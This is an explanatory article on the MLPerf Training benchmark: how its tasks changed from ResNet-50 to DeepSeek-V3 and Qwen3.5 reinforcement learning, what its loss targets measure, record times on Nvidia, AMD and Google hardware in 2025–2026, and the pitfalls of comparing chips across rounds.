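A panel of experts decides which tasks to add, update or remove so that the suite keeps up with the field, insideHPC reports. The panel usually replaces a task because its model is out of date. After v5.0, Llama 3.1 8B replaced BERT, which dates from 2018. AMD, which led the work on the replacement, considers BERT obsolete next to modern language models. FLUX.1, which has 11.9 billion weights, replaced Stable Diffusion v2 at the same time because image generators had grown about tenfold and adopted the transformer, the design behind most language models. MLCommons gave similar reasons for replacing GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which includes newer algorithms and was trained on more text.

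Llama 3.1 8B can be trained on a single server, so more companies can afford to enter. It drew 15% more entries than BERT had. MLPerf's David Kanter said submitters were concentrating on generative AI partly at the expense of other uses.

MLPerf probably dropped ImageNet for similar reasons. ResNet-50 was nine years old, and the largest machines trained it in about 11 seconds, too quickly to put them under sustained load.

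MLCommons' current results page lists v4.1 as ImageNet's last round, but the MLCommons code repository and a copy of the results page from late November 2024, just after the v4.1 results came out, both list v4.0. Both rounds had 17 submitters, but the number of results fell from more than 205 in v4.0 to 155 in v4.1, according to AIwire (2024), which is consistent with ImageNet being dropped after v4.0. The last ImageNet results are therefore from June 2024, and the current page almost certainly contains an error introduced in a later update.

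The table shows when each task left, and its successor if MLPerf replaced it with a newer version of the same kind of task.

| Last round | Task | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| v0.7 | Two translation models | |
| v1.1 | SSD (object detection) | RetinaNet |
| v2.1 | Go | |
| v2.1 | DLRM (recommendation) | DLRM-DCNv2 |
| v3.1 | Mask R-CNN (object detection), speech recognition | |
| v4.0 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, medical image segmentation | |
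| v4.1 | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| v5.0 | BERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
| v5.0 | Stable Diffusion v2 | FLUX.1 |
| v5.1 | RetinaNet, R-GAT (classifying items in a network) | |
| v6.0 | Llama 3.1 405B | |
| v6.0 | DLRM-DCNv2 | DLRMv4 |

ImageNet lasted ten rounds in the suite, and Llama 3.1 405B only three. The suite lost its last image recognition task when RetinaNet was removed.

Three of the seven tasks in v6.1 are pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They train DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. A fourth task fine-tunes Llama 2 70B, adapting the already trained model to summarise government reports. Two others train FLUX.1 for image generation and DLRMv4 for recommendation.

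The seventh, new in v6.1, is reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B language model. The model writes several answers to each problem, each answer gets a score, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A run therefore has to generate a lot of text as well as train on it. Nvidia entered the task with two text-generation programs.

### What a language model's quality target measures

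The target for a pretraining task is a loss on held-out text. At each position, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and

loss = −average of ln p

A loss of 3.6, which MLCommons also calls log perplexity, corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of e^−3.6, or 2.7%, for the correct token. Like ImageNet's 75.9% accuracy target, this target exposes speed-ups that harm the network. That check still matters because MLCommons (2026) reports that submitters in v6.0 used several recipes for training with 4-bit numbers.

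| Task | Target loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.69 | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.6 | 0.37% |

Llama 3.1 405B has fifty times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, yet its target is far easier because its runs have an unusual starting point. The task force first tried starting runs from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, made after training the model on 32 billion tokens. This checkpoint was still unstable, so MLCommons chose to start from Meta's fully trained model. But that model would have learned nothing new from the benchmark's web text.

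The task force therefore replaced Meta's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and numbers them. Meta's has 128,000 tokens, and the replacement, from another model, Mixtral 8x22B, has 32,000. Most token numbers now stand for different pieces of text, so the trained model at first predicts badly and has to relearn which number means what. A run measures how long this takes. Loss targets also depend on the tokenizer, so the figures in the table don't rank the models by quality.

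GPT-3 runs also started from a checkpoint to shorten the run, as xpu.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* points out. The smaller pretraining tasks start from random weights, as ResNet-50 did. AMD explains that with Llama 3.1 8B, this means entrants don't have to convert a checkpoint to fit their software. These smaller tasks cover only the beginning of training. Shriya Rishab, who co-chairs the working group, described the GPT-OSS 20B task as "a representative sliver of end-to-end training". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning always start from trained models.

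The ImageNet task timed training from random weights to a usable network. None of the language-model pretraining tasks does this. The FLUX.1 image-generation task also leaves out some of the work, because MLCommons (2025) supplies precomputed encodings of the images and captions.

### How much of DeepSeek-V3's training fits into two minutes

NVIDIA ended its v6.0 post by promising to compress "multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours". The 2.02-minute result is no evidence that anyone can do this for DeepSeek-V3. The same post gives a speed of 6,338 tokens per second per GPU for this model on Nvidia's GB300 system. If all 8,192 GPUs had worked at that rate for 2.02 minutes, they would have processed

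6,338 × 8,192 × 121 seconds ≈ 6.3 billion tokens

DeepSeek, the model's developer, reported pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. At the same speed, that would take 79 hours. A real run would take longer, because each GPU does less useful work in a cluster of that size and hardware fails during long runs.

The short run is still a fair test of a machine's speed. A long pretraining run repeats the same kind of update many thousands of times, so a system that finishes the sample twice as fast should finish the full job about twice as fast if it keeps running without failures. Results also vary little between runs. MLCommons (2026) reports a coefficient of variation of 1.5%, compared with 6.7% for single-server ResNet-50 runs in v0.5.

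### The fastest times in 2025 and 2026

MLCommons' announcements include the number of systems and submitters but not the training times. The times below come from Nvidia's posts, which identify the entries in MLCommons' results table. Nvidia's GPUs had the fastest result on every task in these two rounds.

| Task | v5.1, November 2025 | v6.0, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | – | 2.02 min, 8,192 GPUs |
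| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min, 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 min, 8,192 GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min, 512 GPUs | 4.46 min, 1,024 GPUs |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | 7.43 min, 512 GPUs |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 0.40 min, 512 GPUs | 0.40 min, 512 GPUs |
| FLUX.1 | 12.5 min, 1,152 GPUs | 17.1 min, 512 GPUs |
| DLRM-DCNv2 | 0.71 min, 64 GPUs | 0.67 min, 64 GPUs |
| R-GAT | 0.84 min, 256 GPUs | – |
| RetinaNet | 1.4 min, 512 GPUs | – |

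The cloud company CoreWeave set the DeepSeek-V3 record. Its training time fell from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs to 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so four times as many GPUs made training 2.7 times as fast. CoreWeave nevertheless describes its scaling as near-linear in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of statements by submitters.

In v6.1 (November 2026), Nvidia entered its new Vera Rubin GPUs. According to Nvidia, 1,024 of them took 4.14 minutes on DeepSeek-V3, while the same number of GB300 GPUs, the previous generation, took 8.03. The round's fastest time on this task came from a cluster of 10,240 GB300s. On the new reinforcement-learning task, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 10.44 minutes.

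AMD entered fewer of the suite's tasks, covering fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and FLUX.1 in v6.0 (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, 2026). AMD told MLCommons that its performance on the fine-tuning task had improved 3.5-fold since v5.0, a gain that combines a newer chip with a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. Oracle, working with AMD, trained FLUX.1 on 512 of AMD's MI300X chips, the same number of GPUs as Nvidia's fastest entry on that task. In v5.0, Genkina judged AMD to be one generation behind Nvidia because its newest chip only matched the H200, Blackwell's predecessor, on fine-tuning. AMD says its MI355X is now competitive with Nvidia's B200 on both language tasks it entered.

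In v6.0, Google submitted results only for DeepSeek-V3, using Nvidia GPUs. Its own Ironwood TPUs appeared in v6.1. According to Wccftech, every DeepSeek-V3 entry in v6.0 used Nvidia chips, so results on the suite's largest task compared different Nvidia systems and the companies that ran them.

### Following one task from round to round

The simplest way to avoid the break between tasks is to compare times only within one task, but the hardware used for the record still changes. The best Llama 3.1 405B time fell from 10 minutes to 7.07 minutes between v5.1 and v6.0, a 1.4-fold improvement, but the later run used 1.6 times as many GPUs and 13% more GPU-minutes.

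FLUX.1's best time rose by 37% in v6.0, from 12.5 minutes to 17.1, even though the accelerator-minutes used by the fastest entry fell by 39%. The time rose because that entry used only 512 GPUs, compared with 1,152 in the previous round.

The method also works only while a task stays in the suite. Llama 3.1 405B provided three data points over a year. Of the tasks in v4.0, ImageNet's last round, only Llama 2 70B fine-tuning was still in the suite in v6.1. Its record was 0.40 minutes in both v5.1 and v6.0.

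### Comparing equal numbers of accelerators

Comparing systems with the same number of chips removes the effect of scale, as Google did in 2020 with 64 chips. In v5.0, NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B in 269.12 minutes on 512 Hopper GPUs and in 121.09 minutes on 512 GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell, so the newer chips were 2.2 times as fast.

The ratio depends on the size chosen, though. Wccftech lists v6.0 times on DeepSeek-V3 for two versions of Blackwell at five sizes:

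| GPUs | GB200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.4 min | 33.4 min | 1.48 |
| 512 | 27.6 min | 17.5 min | 1.58 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 min | 5.54 min | 1.42 |
| 4,096 | 4.38 min | 3.09 min | 1.42 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 min | 2.02 min | 1.65 |

The GB300 is faster at every size, but its lead varies from 42% to 65% with no steady pattern. Part of that variation is probably because different companies ran clusters of different sizes with their own networks and settings.

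Chip counts are also an uneven basis for comparison because chips draw different amounts of power. Nvidia attributes the GB300's lead partly to a larger power budget. Krai, a British benchmarking company, found that the fine-tuning task took 30–35% longer on Nvidia's GH200 than on the same number of H200s. The GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, which Krai thinks explains most of the difference. Comparing the two by chip count would make the GH200 look much worse than comparing them by energy use.

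The training settings also have to suit the size of the system. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of 72 GPUs in 475 minutes. On the same hardware, shortening the warm-up cut the time to 158 minutes, and using a smaller minibatch as well cut it to 50. HPE entered the two faster runs in the open division, so comparing single racks in the closed division would reveal little of this improvement.

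Using the same number of chips is good for comparing two kinds of chip on one task, but it doesn't make training times comparable across tasks. Training ResNet-50 on 512 GPUs is still a different job from training DeepSeek-V3 on 512 GPUs.

### Chaining ratios

Statisticians face the same problem with consumer prices, because shops stop selling old products and start selling new ones. They compare each period with the next using products on sale in both, then multiply the ratios. The same can be done with training times. On the figures above, Blackwell was 2.22 times as fast as Hopper on Llama 3.1 405B, the GB300 was 1.58 times as fast as the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3 at 512 GPUs, and Vera Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3. So from Hopper to Vera Rubin the gain per GPU is

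2.22 × 1.58 × 1.94 = 6.8

The product depends on which task is chosen for each link. In v6.1, Vera Rubin's advantage per GPU was twofold on DeepSeek-V3, 1.6-fold on GPT-OSS 20B and 1.4-fold on recommendation and reinforcement learning. With 1.4 as the last link, the chain gives 4.9 instead of 6.8. Each further link adds another such choice. No real job corresponds to the product. The chain also leaves out software improvements on the same chip. NVIDIA reports that three months of software work made the GB300 1.3 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, and a comparison of two chips within one round can't include that gain for either chip.

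The age of the tasks also distorts the comparison, because speed-ups are largest soon after a task enters the suite, while engineers are still removing obvious waste. Between v4.1 and v5.0, the fastest times on eight-processor systems improved 2.28-fold for Stable Diffusion and 2.10-fold for fine-tuning. RetinaNet, an older task, improved only 1.43-fold on 64 processors from v3.1 to v5.0, a period three times as long. A chain that moves to each new task as soon as it arrives will accumulate these early gains and overstate progress, while one that stays with old tasks until they leave the suite will understate it, because companies have stopped working on them.

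MLCommons handles the break differently, with a chart that places each task on the Moore's law trend line at the date the task entered the suite and plots improvement from there. The chart shows fairly whether a task has since improved faster than Moore's law. But it assumes that progress before that date exactly matched Moore's law, so the height of a new task's line doesn't show how its systems compare with those of 2018.

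### Why times jump when a larger model arrives

The best time for the suite's main language-model task can rise sharply when a larger model replaces a smaller one, as it did when Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-3. It then falls over the following rounds. Some people read the jumps as a sign that hardware is improving more slowly than models are growing. This is partly right, because the new task would have taken no longer than the old one if chips and clusters had improved as fast as the work grew.

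But the suite adopts new models in steps, while hardware improves in every round. When MLPerf v5.0 replaced GPT-3, from 2020, with Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, it added four years of model growth at once, but hardware had improved for only six months since v4.1. Training time would have jumped even if hardware had kept up with models over the whole four years.

The length of a run also depends on the task's designers, who pick the starting weights and the target and try to keep the run affordable. With a target loss of 5 instead of 5.6, Llama 3.1 405B would have taken longer to train on the same machines, and the jump in training time would have been larger.

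The clearest counterexample is DeepSeek-V3, the largest model the suite has ever had, with 1.7 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. In v6.0, it took 3.34 minutes on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, while Llama 3.1 405B took 7.07 minutes on the same number of those GPUs. One reason is that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It uses 37 billion of its weights per token, about a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Since the best time can differ this much between models on the same chips, a rise after the task changes doesn't by itself show that hardware is falling behind.
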